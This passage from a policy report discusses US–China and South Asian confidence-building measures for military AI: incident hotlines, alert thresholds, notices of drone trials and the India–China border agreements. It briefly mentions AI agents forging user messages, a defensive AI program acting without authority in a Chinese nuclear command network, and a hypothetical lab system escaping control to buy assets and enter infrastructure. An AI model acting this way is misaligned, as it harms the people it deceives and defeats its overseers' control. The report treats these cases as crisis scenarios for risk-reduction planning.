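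Huxiu suggests that the CNN story prompted the agreement on the channel, because it appeared two days before the New York meeting. Neither government has made that connection, and their presidents had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI. The story may still have made officials pay more attention to incidents.

### Which incidents should trigger a warning?

Nobody has publicly defined a reportable incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on this, on who would staff the channel, or on what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists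 that the two countries have not agreed on when to notify each other or how to respond. In his view, one of them could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

The number of incidents depends heavily on how they are defined. Huxiu cites a Stanford University report that found 362 AI incidents in 2025, and CLTR, a British organisation that recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026 alone. Some of the difference may be real growth, but the two sources also count different things. CLTR's cases include software agents that forged messages from users, which would be of little interest to a foreign defence ministry.

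If the channel carried every case of that kind, at CLTR's July rate of about ten a day, the receiving office would get some 3,600 alerts a year. If one of them were dangerous and staff wrongly marked 2% of the others as urgent, they would raise 72 false alarms that year. With 36 alerts and the same error rate, they would average fewer than one false alarm a year. The American and Russian risk reduction centres handled a volume comparable to the larger number under New START, but their messages followed set formats and rarely required anyone to judge quickly whether one was alarming.

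A very high threshold causes different problems. If a government has to report an incident only when it poses a "serious national security threat", its officials must first conclude that their own system poses one and then admit it to a rival, so they will usually find a reason to wait. The line might then go unused for years, with untrained staff at both ends, and the first message would cause alarm simply by arriving. The older US–Russian arrangement for cyber incidents came close to this, with only a handful of messages a year.

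| Rule for sending a warning | An event that would qualify | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended action by an AI system | An agent forges a user's message | Thousands of alerts a year, almost all harmless |
| An AI system acts without authority in the other country's networks, waters or airspace, or against its forces | A drone loses contact and crosses into the other side's airspace | Far fewer alerts, most of them worth reading |
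| A serious national security threat | An AI system disrupts a nuclear command network | Almost no alerts, and late ones |

The middle rule, which is an illustration, depends on where the system acted and what it did, so officials can set the threshold without calculating risk. Sisson has pointed out that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any type of military AI crisis is, but officials can usually tell whether a drone has crossed a line on a map.

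The rule would still not cover the cargo ship incident, because the chatbot did nothing in Chinese waters and American troops would have boarded the ship on human orders. To cover it, the rule would also have to include actions people take because of a mistaken AI output. Under that broader rule, Washington might have sent a warning if the troops had already reached the ship. It would very likely not have reported an operation it had called off in time, because Beijing would have learned from the report how American forces track Chinese shipping.

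### One incident, step by step

American and Chinese experts in the unofficial dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University want their governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. Baptista and Chen report that a government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. Tianjiao Jiang, one of the experts, says a clash could begin when one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates.

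Suppose an American program guarding a military network traces an intruder to a server in China and starts disabling accounts there. Its operators do not know that the server belongs to a network that carries orders to China's nuclear forces. At 2:00 a.m. in Beijing, during a week of tension over Taiwan, Chinese officers find they are losing access to it.

By 2:04 the American operators can see that their program has left the network it was supposed to defend. They can't tell what the Chinese server is for, so a rule about nuclear systems would not prompt them to send a warning, but a rule about unauthorised action in Chinese networks would. The Chinese officers know better than the Americans what is at stake, so the channel has to let them ask questions as well as receive warnings. But if they ask about that particular server, they reveal that it matters and that they have noticed the intrusion.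 They could limit what they reveal by giving only the time, the type of disruption and the internet address it came from.

Somebody must then decide to use the line. Huxiu reports that the two governments had not settled who would judge whether a threat was serious, and that China objected to letting one side define this alone. The simplest solution is to let either side open the channel on its own judgment and to agree beforehand that a message is not an admission of fault. The duty officer would also need standing permission to send a message. If the American officer has to consult the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House first, an overnight warning may not go out until morning.

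The first message about an AI incident should go out before any investigation, perhaps within ten minutes of discovery. India took two days to explain its missile accident in 2022, which would be far too long here.

Who answers the channel matters just as much. Bessent leads for the United States, but a Treasury official cannot stop a military cyber program and would not normally know which Chinese officers to reassure. Huxiu found in late September that no Chinese agency had clearly taken on the channel. Baptista and Chen note that the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI, while in the United States the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share the subject. Whoever answers in Beijing must be able to pass the warning to the people running the disrupted network. Norway's advance notice of a 1995 rocket launch failed because it did not reach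 Russia's radar operators.

At 2:12 the American officer sends a message. Jiang's proposal would allow a government to describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The most useful first message would probably include:

- the time the activity began and the networks or area affected, as far as the sender knows;
- whether the sender has stopped the system, and if not, what it is doing to stop it;
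- anything the receiver can do to block the system, such as refusing connections from certain addresses;
- the time of the next message.

It would leave out the program's name, its code, the weakness it exploited, and the cause, which nobody would know after twelve minutes.

The Chinese duty officer then has to respond to the message, and LaRoche's complaint about the lack of an agreed response applies here. The two governments could agree that the officer will acknowledge the message, pass it to the affected command and report back at a fixed time on whether the disruption has stopped. Meanwhile, the command would require human approval for any automated counterattack. China would not have to believe the Americans or stop defending itself, and it could still cut off the network and put some forces on alert.

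China typically keeps its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so its leaders would probably not have to decide about a nuclear launch within those minutes. But they might have to decide whether to move missile launchers out of their bases or attack American networks in return, and either could alarm Washington before the American operators had found the fault. A twelve-minute-old message would mainly help delay those decisions.

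### Could the warning be a trick?

A government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same message, hoping that Chinese officers would hold back while the program finished its work. The officers would have no flight path to check the message against.

The sender can make the message more credible by giving the receiver a way to stop the program. Suppose Chinese officers think there is a 20% chance that the intrusion is deliberate, and that Americans would send a reassuring message after 80% of accidents and 40% of attacks. Receiving the message would lower the officers' estimate only to 11%, while receiving no message would raise it to 43%. Now suppose the message includes instructions that do stop the program, which Americans could provide after half of all accidents but would provide in only 5% of attacks. The estimate would then fall to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but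 working instructions should lower the estimate more than reassuring words whenever an attacker would lose more by stopping the program than by sending the words.

Even instructions that work would not prove that the sender is honest, because an attacker might already have copied what it wanted or left a second program behind. Chinese engineers would have to keep searching the network, and Chinese commanders could reasonably stay on alert during the search. The sender can also reduce suspicion by having reported small incidents honestly in the past, although an attacker might build such a record for this purpose.

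A more common problem may be that the sender does not know what happened. The program could have misread its instructions, or a third party could have taken control of it. An intelligence agency could be running it without telling the officer on the line, who would deny American involvement in good faith. A government that later changes its account, as India did after its missile accident, looks dishonest even when it was only mistaken.

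Leaving the cause out of the first message deals with part of this problem. "We are still investigating" is a weak reassurance, but the sender will not have to retract it. The officer could add that American forces are checking whether the program is theirs, so China at least knows that someone in Washington is looking into it. But the channel cannot make up for bad record-keeping. If the program's logs don't record who started it and on what instructions, the second and third messages will be no more informative than the first.

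### Would anyone answer?

For emergencies, the United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals, set up in 1998, and a telephone link between their defence ministries, set up in 2008 (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Governments classify most of what passes over such lines, so the public record is short and may be unrepresentative.

The best-known success came in 2020, after American defence officials learned that China's armed forces seriously feared a surprise American attack that autumn. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly used the military link to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming and that he would call ahead if that changed. The best-known failure came in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon that Washington suspected of spying crossed the United States and Chinese officials refused to take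 their American counterparts' calls about it.

The balloon is the closer parallel to an AI incident because one country's object had turned up where it should not have been and the other country wanted an explanation. China, which owned the balloon, did not answer. In 2020 the Americans were offering reassurance that China wanted to hear, which made the call easier to take.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silence to how the Chinese government makes decisions. She wrote in January 2026 that nobody in the system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own. The 1963 hotline solved a technical problem. Ruhl recalls that before it was set up, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give his telegrams to a messenger and hope that the messenger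 went straight to the Western Union office. If Freeman is right, better equipment will not help with the Chinese silence, because officers would still need permission to speak.

Chinese leaders might make a reply more likely by approving a few fixed responses in advance, beginning with one that only confirms receipt. A colonel who answered would then be following an order. Leaders might not stick to this in a crisis, when they may see silence as a way to apply pressure, but confirming receipt reveals less than discussing the message.

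Ruhl sees the balloon episode as a reason to build a shared habit of using hotlines. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. They write that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but they published their piece a few hours before the White House released its text. An earlier article from the institute, *Ahead of Beijing* by Kelly and Beall, presents quiet preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing as the foundation for serious talks.

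Regular contact seems to help, but the evidence is limited. Godek and Elmgren cite the US and Chinese navies' consultations on safety at sea to argue that the two governments can sustain a dialogue when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both get some value from it. Despite those consultations, calls went unanswered in 2023. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, a former US diplomat recalls that earlier efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes.

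The new dialogue has already survived some disputes. In early September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models, and China still attended the New York meeting. On 16 November Washington tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, three days before the two presidents met. Trade may be the next test, because the dialogue began as part of the trade talks and the current tariff truce expires in January 2027. The presidents have agreed to maintain the truce, but if they change their minds, the AI dialogue could stop too.

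### What a permanent centre would add

A warning channel carries a message when something has gone wrong, while the staff of a data-exchange centre for AI would also be in contact on ordinary days. Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that would do much of what such a centre would do, though they do not propose a centre by that name. Participants would develop shared definitions of incidents, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry.

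Routine exchange would ease the dilemma over thresholds. The two offices could exchange monthly lists of minor incidents and reserve the urgent line for the few that met a stricter threshold. Staff would learn what an ordinary malfunction looked like, and a strange message at night would come from an office they had dealt with for years. They could also exchange test messages every few hours, as the American and Russian centres do, so that neither side discovered a broken line during an emergency.

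Reviews would let both sides find delays in the warning process, which a telephone call cannot do. In the server example, American and Chinese specialists could meet a month later to compare when each side noticed the intrusion, sent a message and acted on it. They might find that the American warning took eight minutes to write and forty to reach the right Chinese command. They could fix that delay without showing each other their software.

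Ruhl also proposes advance notices, modelled on the US–Soviet agreement of 1971, which covered both nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. Each country would notify the other of major AI training runs and of newly deployed military systems that use AI. These notices would give the offices regular work, but they would also expose each side's progress and be hard to check. Governments would probably accept them later than a list of accidents, if at all.

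The planned US–Russian centre in Moscow is a limited model for an AI centre, because both countries could have detected the same missile launches with their own sensors. Satellites cannot detect a program malfunctioning inside a headquarters, so an AI centre would mostly hold what each government chose to report about itself, and two linked national offices would be enough to exchange those reports.

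The exception is a program that both countries can observe. If an AI agent of unknown origin were breaking into computers around the world, American and Chinese engineers would each record the addresses it used and the methods it tried, and the offices could compare their records. Ruhl imagines a civilian laboratory in a third country losing control of an advanced system, which then buys assets on the world's stock markets and tries to enter critical infrastructure. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, similarly suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports. Neither side would have to confess to anything, though each would show the other something about what its defences can detect.

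## Which AI measures could India, Pakistan and China adopt?

India and Pakistan already have a military hotline and a standard form for announcing missile tests, and Indian and Chinese officers can telephone each other across their disputed border. None of these arrangements mentions AI, but officers could use the telephone lines to report a stray drone without a new agreement. Most proposals for the region go further and would require either talks of a kind that Indian and Pakistani nuclear experts last held in 2012 or a role for China that Beijing does not want.

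### What the three armed forces have and what they have announced

The best-documented Indian system is used for border surveillance. By October 2023 India had deployed 140 AI-based surveillance systems, which combine cameras, other sensors, radar and drone video. South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, reports that they are along the border with Pakistan. *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* (Mirza and Mujahid, 2025), an article in an Islamabad think tank's journal, reports that they are along the borders with both Pakistan and China. It also reports that the Indian army received its first batch of armed swarm drones in 2023.

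Other Indian systems are still plans. In July 2026 the army was looking for a one-way attack drone with a range of 1,000 km, a speed of at least 400 km/h and AI-enabled targeting that works without satellite navigation, according to The Week's *Indian Army on the hunt for its next big AI-powered weapon* (2026). At 400 km/h the drone would take 45 minutes to cover 300 km, so if Pakistani radar picked up a stray one early, officers would have far more time to ask about it than about a missile. The air force has also published a plan for drone warfare. Rana's *How the Indian Air Force is preparing for drone warfare* (2026) reports that the air force expects possible swarm attacks on its western and northern fronts, which face Pakistan and China.

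Pakistan has bought many of its drones from China and Turkey. Its air force opened an AI centre in 2020 and its army opened one in 2022, but South Asian Voices noted that Pakistan had not officially confirmed using AI in its weapons. Mirza and Mujahid claim more than their sources support. They cite a trade-press article when they call the Shahpar-II, a Pakistani armed drone, an autonomous weapon that can find and destroy targets. They also describe the Shaheen-III ballistic missile as equipped with AI, citing a newspaper report of a flight test.

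Hasnain's *Beyond Conventional War* reports that on 18 September 2026 a Turkish company agreed to supply Pakistan with 100,000 small attack drones over three years, partly through local assembly. A pilot normally steers such a drone through its camera, so the order is better evidence of the size of Pakistan's drone force than of its use of AI. The same day, Business Today's *Powerus Pakistan drone deal ups stakes* (2026) reported another drone deal and a statement by Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, that his country was not in an arms race with India.

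China has the largest armed forces of the three and discloses little about how they use AI near India. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as approaching. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and four-legged robots, but this is weak evidence that units can use such machines in the Himalayas.

| | Apparently in service | Ordered, sought or displayed |
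|---|---|---|
| India | Border surveillance systems, an automated air-defence network, some swarm drones | Long-range attack drones with AI-enabled targeting |
| Pakistan | Chinese, Turkish and domestic armed drones, with an unknown amount of AI | 100,000 small attack drones |
| China | Armed drones, including types sold to Pakistan; other uses largely undisclosed | Uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and ground robots |

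### What each side says about AI in the May 2025 fighting

Indian and Pakistani writers both credit AI with successes for their own side. In *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code* (2026), Ranjan, an Indian civil servant who argues for more home-grown defence software, praises the Akashteer network for its performance in Operation Sindoor, as India calls its campaign. Akashteer links the Indian army's air-defence radars and weapons. Outlook India's *Modern Warfare Explained* (2026) reports that in November 2026 India's most senior officer, N. S. Raja Subramani, also cited the operation in explaining how cheap drones and AI are changing war.

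Mirza and Mujahid call the conflict the first in which two states used AI effectively against each other. They report that Pakistan sent 400 to 500 drones into India, some of them to make Indian air-defence crews switch on their radars and so reveal the radars' locations. They also say Pakistan "is believed" to have used AI-assisted jamming, but do not say who believes this.

Pakistani officials have also used the fighting as a warning. In September 2025 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that, for the first time, a nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and dual-capable cruise missiles against another. He may have been thinking of the Israeli-made Harpy, which Mirza and Mujahid list among India's drones. A Harpy circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives at their source without an operator choosing the target. It therefore counts as an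 autonomous weapon, although its decades-old design does not need modern AI.

Neither government has published logs or other records that outsiders could use to work out what the software decided. If a rule required notice of "AI weapons", the two governments would argue over whether the Harpy or the Shahpar-II qualified. This is another reason to base notices on the number of aircraft.

### What the three governments have said about rules

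| | India | Pakistan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons (2023) | Against | For | Abstained |
| US-led political declaration (2023) | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| REAIM document from A Coruña (2026) | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed |

Pakistan has been the keenest of the three on binding rules and has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. India prefers to leave the subject to expert talks under an existing UN convention on conventional weapons. It was one of five states that opposed the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons in committee, while 164 supported it, according to the United Nations. China has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few armies would want one. Under its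 definition, for example, nobody could stop the weapon after launch.

A government can oppose a global resolution and still want an arrangement with a neighbour, so Mirza and Mujahid go too far in taking India's vote as proof that it has no interest in confidence-building measures for AI. India also has its own framework for judging whether its armed forces can trust an AI system, which its military leaders launched in October 2024, according to The News International, a Pakistani newspaper.

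India, Pakistan and China came closest to each other on nuclear command, where all three abstained on a United Nations resolution. The UN record shows that it demanded human "control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those with AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that the United States and five other nuclear-armed states voted against it. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

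The abstentions do not show that the three governments reject human control. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds the same principle in India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva. India had already warned there in 1988 that nuclear command systems might become increasingly automated. In Lima in 2024, China and the United States affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

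The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers of the A Coruña document, including Pakistan but not India or China. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that the document's principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". India could cite Pakistan's endorsement when asking how it oversees its own systems, but Pakistan could use the security exception to decline, and India has not accepted the same principles.

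China endorsed REAIM's first document in The Hague in 2023 but not the later ones. It still hosts discussion of military AI. In Beijing in September 2026, Sujan Chinoy, who heads a research institute that India's defence ministry funds, called for global norms on military AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026).

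### Why an agreement between two of them involves the third

India builds its forces with China in view, and Pakistan responds to what India builds. *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (Saalman and Topychkanov, 2021), a SIPRI study, cites a Russian expert who calls this a "cascade security dilemma". In this account, the cascade begins with China trying to make up for American advantages. If India developed a drone swarm to hold a Himalayan pass, Pakistan might therefore treat it as a threat to its own missile launchers.

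The second difficulty is that Pakistan and China share military information. In July 2025 the Indian army's deputy chief, Rahul Singh, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the May fighting. He said that while the two armies were discussing a ceasefire, Pakistani officers mentioned a particular Indian weapon that was ready to fire. Pakistan denied having outside help, and China described its defence ties with Pakistan as normal cooperation. Indian officials who believe Singh's claim will assume that anything they tell Pakistan could reach China.

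That is a weak argument against simple notices. India already notifies Pakistan of tests of the Agni-5, a missile whose range matters mainly to China, and it publicly warns pilots and ships of the danger area. China learns little more from the date in the notification. A description of what Indian drones do when an enemy jams them would be much more valuable to China, because its forces might face the same drones.

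India could reduce the risk by announcing drone trials near Pakistan but not those near China, much as Russia and China announce only launches in certain directions. This would conceal where and when trials take place in the Himalayas, but not how the drones generally behave if the armed forces use the same model on both fronts.

Pakistan has a similar problem with its suppliers. If a Chinese-made drone crossed the border after a software fault, Pakistani officers might not know the cause, and the manufacturer might not let them describe it. An incident message that gave only the drone's position, its likely course and whether it was armed would not require them to explain the fault.

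Most of the Chinese experts in the SIPRI study opposed talks among all three countries, because China would have to take sides and acknowledge both neighbours as nuclear-weapon states. Several Indian experts replied that long-term progress was unlikely without China. India is not part of the dialogue on nuclear risks that China, Russia and the United States promised in November 2026. An editorial in The New Indian Express, *Shenzhen Declaration carves clear tasks for middle powers like India* (2026), argues that India must have a say in the new rules.

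### How the India–China border agreements held in 2020

India and China have no agreement on missile tests, but they do have several on the Line of Actual Control, the disputed line that separates their forces. In 1993 they promised to respect the line and not to use force. An agreement of November 1996 added detailed rules:

- Each side should avoid exercises of more than one division, about 15,000 troops, near the line, and should give notice of those with more than about 5,000.
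- Combat aircraft, including reconnaissance aircraft, may not fly within ten kilometres of the line without permission.
- Nobody may open fire or set off explosions within two kilometres of it.
- Local commanders should hold meetings and maintain telephone links.

A 2005 protocol required patrols that met face to face to stop and return to base, and a 2013 agreement barred them from following each other.

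These rules failed to prevent the 2020 crisis. India accused China of massing troops along the line in Ladakh in breach of the agreements, while China accused Indian soldiers of crossing it. Senior commanders met on 6 June and agreed to pull back. On 15 June, soldiers from the two sides fought in the Galwan valley with clubs, stones and iron bars. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four Chinese deaths. According to Indian accounts, the fight began when Indian troops went to check whether the Chinese had removed a post as agreed.

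Soldiers obeyed the rule against opening fire even in that fight, which probably kept the death toll down. They broke it on 7 September, when warning shots were fired for the first time in 45 years and each side blamed the other. The hotlines and commanders' meetings continued. Saalman and Topychkanov note that Russia gave the two governments a place to talk. The two foreign ministers met in Moscow that month. The governments did not agree on patrols at the last disputed points until October 2024.

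The border communication lines between India and China have already handled the kind of accident an AI channel would cover. In December 2017, a few months after a long standoff at Doklam, an Indian drone on a training flight lost contact with its operators and crossed from Sikkim into Chinese-held territory. India said that its border staff alerted their Chinese counterparts at once, and that the Chinese replied with the drone's location. China publicly protested the intrusion, but the incident did not escalate. This was an easy case because the drone was unarmed and the standoff was over. Even so, India alerted China promptly, which it failed to do with Pakistan after its missile accident in 2022.

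The 1996 rules between India and China would be hard to apply to newer drones for two reasons. The text mentions reconnaissance aircraft but not uncrewed ones, so each side could read it differently. The two countries have also never agreed where the whole Line of Actual Control runs. Indian and Chinese engineers programming drones to turn back at the line would enter different coordinates, so a drone that worked perfectly could still cross the line as the other side draws it. A buffer of several kilometres would help where the two maps differ by less than that.

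### How SIPRI sorted the proposals in 2021

Saalman and Topychkanov collected ideas through workshops and interviews with experts from India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the United States, whose fields ranged from nuclear weapons to regional politics. The researchers then judged the strengths and weaknesses of each idea and sorted the ideas into three groups. They did not use numerical scores or rank the ideas within a group, so the groups reflect their own judgement rather than a poll of the experts.

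| Group | Number of proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More viable | 6 | Exercises on invented crises; India–China nuclear dialogues; notice of nuclear accidents at sea; multilateral talks on AI and nuclear risk |
| Moderately viable | 14 | India–Pakistan hotlines and launch notices; a nuclear risk reduction centre; three-way nuclear dialogues; talks on cyberattacks against nuclear command |
| Less viable | 8 | Exercises based on real crises; exchanges between nuclear command centres; an India–Pakistan promise not to use nuclear weapons first |

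Small changes could move an idea from one group to another. An exercise set in an invented crisis ranks as more viable, while one based on the 2019 Balakot crisis ranks as less viable because each government would defend what it did. Most of the experts also preferred limits on how states use new weapons to limits on developing them. One reason, according to an American participant, is that private companies do much of the work on AI.

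Almost all the measures in the "more viable" group are discussions. Only one of them, the agreement on nuclear accidents at sea, would require anyone to send a message during an emergency. Hotlines and launch notifications already exist and could help in a crisis, but they are in the middle group because of doubts about whether the two sides would implement or expand them. Saalman and Topychkanov warn that a hotline has little value if nobody with authority answers it.

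The study predates the missile accident of 2022 and the fighting of 2025. Those events probably made official talks harder and the need for an incident channel clearer. The study's judgement on China seems less outdated, because China has still not joined three-way nuclear talks.

### What researchers in the region propose for AI

The oldest idea is to add cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement on missile tests. Frank O'Donnell argued for a broader agreement in a 2017 Stimson Center article, and an American expert in the SIPRI study recommended notice of both ballistic and cruise missile tests. The same procedure could cover drones, with a form like the one for a swarm trial. Armies fly drones much more often than they test missiles, so the two sides would need a threshold high enough to keep their foreign offices from handling forms every day.

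Several authors want a communication channel for AI. An article in South Asian Voices proposes a dedicated channel between India and Pakistan, along with a system for reporting incidents. Pakistani researchers Yasir Hussain and Dalir Khan also call for "robust communication channels" in The News International. Anand and Nagaich suggest hotlines for AI incidents, with named contacts for technical, policy and diplomatic questions. Their proposal is for many countries rather than Pakistan in particular, but it shows that the idea also has supporters in the Indian military.

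An article in South Asian Voices recommends a joint code of conduct for using AI in military operations. Hussain and Khan similarly propose agreements on responsible use. Neither article includes draft rules, so it is hard to tell whether a code would add anything to what both armies already say about themselves. A useful rule would have to be specific, such as a ban, within a certain distance of the Line of Control, on armed drones that choose their own targets.

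Hussain and Khan also want the two countries to discuss AI in command systems. They fear that faster software could encourage India to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. The usual pledge of human control would not remove that fear, so the two governments could also pledge not to launch on a computer's warning alone. Nobody could verify this second pledge, but it would address the danger that Pakistani writers describe.

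The most ambitious proposal is a risk reduction centre. South Asian Voices includes such centres in its list of AI measures, while the Chinese and Pakistani experts who spoke to SIPRI recommended one for nuclear security and radiation accidents. Two linked national offices could cover all three subjects and would avoid the legal disputes that delayed the shared centre in Moscow.

| Proposal | What it reveals | Contact it needs | Could an existing office run it? |
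|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of cruise missile tests | Dates of tests | Written notices, plus talks to amend the agreement | Yes, the foreign offices |
| Notice of large drone trials | Dates and areas | The same | Yes, the foreign offices |
| Channel for AI incidents | That a system failed, and where | A call when something goes wrong | Yes, the military hotline |
| Joint code of conduct | Each army's general rules | Long negotiations and regular reviews | Partly; no office now handles reviews |
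| Pledge on AI in nuclear command | Almost nothing | None, if each government makes its own statement | Yes, the foreign ministries |
| Risk reduction centre | Whatever the two sides agree to send | Daily contact between trained staff | No, though it could take over existing notices |

### Militant groups and the conventional imbalance

Many Indians think these proposals address the wrong danger. Hasnain, a retired general who commanded Indian troops in Kashmir and is now governor of Bihar, writes that India has endured almost four decades of "Pakistan-sponsored proxy warfare". In his view, cheap drones could transform irregular warfare as well as the balance between the two armies. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made the political objection in a speech two days after the May 2025 ceasefire, saying that terror and talks cannot go together. Pakistan denies sponsoring such attacks, and after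 the killings at Pahalgam it offered to take part in a neutral investigation.

If militants flew an armed drone into Indian Kashmir, Pakistan's army would have sent no notice and could truthfully say that none of its drones was missing. India would still suspect that Pakistan had supplied it. An incident channel would let India ask about the drone before retaliating and hold Pakistan to its answer later, though it cannot settle who supplied the drone. Militant attacks weaken the case for a code of conduct more, because India might see the code as restraining its army while leaving militants free to act.

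Pakistani writers worry most about India's larger forces and economy. Pakistani and Indian experts told SIPRI that India's conventional superiority keeps Pakistan from ruling out first use of nuclear weapons. Mirza and Mujahid fear that India could exhaust their country's limited resources by drawing it into an expensive AI arms race. South Asian Voices therefore calls for talks on conventional arms alongside those on AI. On this view, rules for AI alone would leave India's advantage intact and make it safer to use.

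Indians reply that they need those forces against China, and that Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons are themselves a danger. The imbalance gives Pakistan good reason to keep the locations of its drones and launchers secret, but not to refuse a telephone call about a malfunction, since such a call harms the weaker side no more than the stronger one.

### What could start now

The governments could take three steps without trusting each other more than they do now. First, each could state publicly, in its own words, that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons and that a computer's warning alone will never trigger a launch. India and China have already said something close to the first part. Second, each army could order its duty officers to report a stray or malfunctioning drone over the existing hotlines within minutes. Third, India or Pakistan could voluntarily announce cruise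 missile tests on the form they already use for ballistic ones. None of these steps requires a meeting, and a government that took one would lose little if its rival did not follow.

Unofficial exercises would also be relatively easy to arrange. Anand and Nagaich recommend table-top exercises on AI crises, and the SIPRI study suggests that a fictional scenario would attract more participants than a real one. Retired Indian and Pakistani officers could meet in a third country to work through a simulated drone accident and find out who would call whom.

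Formal amendments would require relations between India and Pakistan to improve at least modestly. Even if both governments wanted to add cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement, their nuclear experts would have to start meeting again. In September 2026, relations were poor enough that each government summoned the other's diplomat over a collision between warships. A code of conduct and a risk reduction centre would require relations to stay better for longer, because officials would have to keep meeting after the next attack in Kashmir.

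India and China have fewer agreements about nuclear weapons than India and Pakistan, but their relations are now better. Xi Jinping visited New Delhi for the BRICS summit in September 2026 (photograph in Hindustan Times, *How India pulled off BRICS consensus on Delhi declaration*, 2026). Nuclear talks would still raise the question of India's status as a nuclear-weapon state, which China does not recognise. A rule on drones near the border would avoid that question. The two armies could add one to their 1996 agreement, starting by deciding whether its ten-kilometre limit applies to drones.

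## Could such measures work between Israel and Iran or between the two Koreas?

Israel and Iran are unlikely to sign anything like the Indian–Pakistani missile test agreement soon, and so are the two Koreas. Israel and Iran have no diplomatic relations, and North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls in 2023, whereas Indian, Pakistani and Chinese officers can telephone each other across their borders. But governments in both regions have passed warnings through third parties, sometimes in wartime, and they could use the same routes to send a message about a stray drone.

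### What Middle Eastern governments drafted in the 1990s

From 1992 to 1995, Israel, thirteen Arab states and a Palestinian delegation discussed transparency measures in a working group called Arms Control and Regional Security, or ACRS. The United States and Russia chaired it as part of the Arab–Israeli peace process. The group held six full sessions and 31 expert meetings, according to a 2001 article that Michael Yaffe, a member of the US delegation, wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

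Few of the delegates had worked on arms control before, so the early meetings resembled seminars. In November 1993 the group separated practical measures from long-term questions such as nuclear weapons. Countries from outside the region led the practical work, with Canada handling maritime rules and Turkey handling notices of military activity.

| Measure | What the delegates drafted | How far it got |
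|---|---|---|
| Notice of military activities | Advance word of large movements, such as at least 4,000 troops and 110 tanks | Nobody sent a notice |
| Incidents at sea | Rules for ships and aircraft that meet | A demonstration off Italy |
| Search and rescue | A framework for working together at sea | A demonstration off Italy |
| Communications network | Linked stations in the capitals, with a permanent hub in Cairo | Ran from March 1995 through a borrowed European hub, then closed in 1999 |
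| Regional security centres | A main centre in Amman, with others in Doha and Tunis | A nearly finished mandate |

The Israeli foreign ministry's list of the centres' tasks, which appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group*, consists mainly of seminars, training and support for regional arrangements. The centres would also have joined the communications network, but they would not have exchanged warning data. Yaffe writes that governments were more comfortable with a place for dialogue than with one that tried to resolve crises.

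Accounts differ on how much the group achieved. The U.S. Department of State's *Middle East Peace Process Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) Working Group* (2001) says the parties implemented none of the agreed measures, while the Israeli research institute INSS (2017) says they had begun to carry out some. The difference probably depends on whether one counts the network and the demonstrations at sea. There are no official minutes to check, because the parties agreed not to keep any.

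Notte and Kane (2022), in *An Oral History of the Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) Working Group*, partly fill that gap with interviews of 40 former delegates. One recalled an Israeli admiral saying he would order his captains to read and follow the draft rules for encounters at sea, whatever the other navies did. If an Arab ship used the agreed signals, the admiral said, "our guys will know what you're talking about." But a Canadian diplomat remembered that some delegations would not even supply a telephone number for search and rescue.

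### Why the talks stopped

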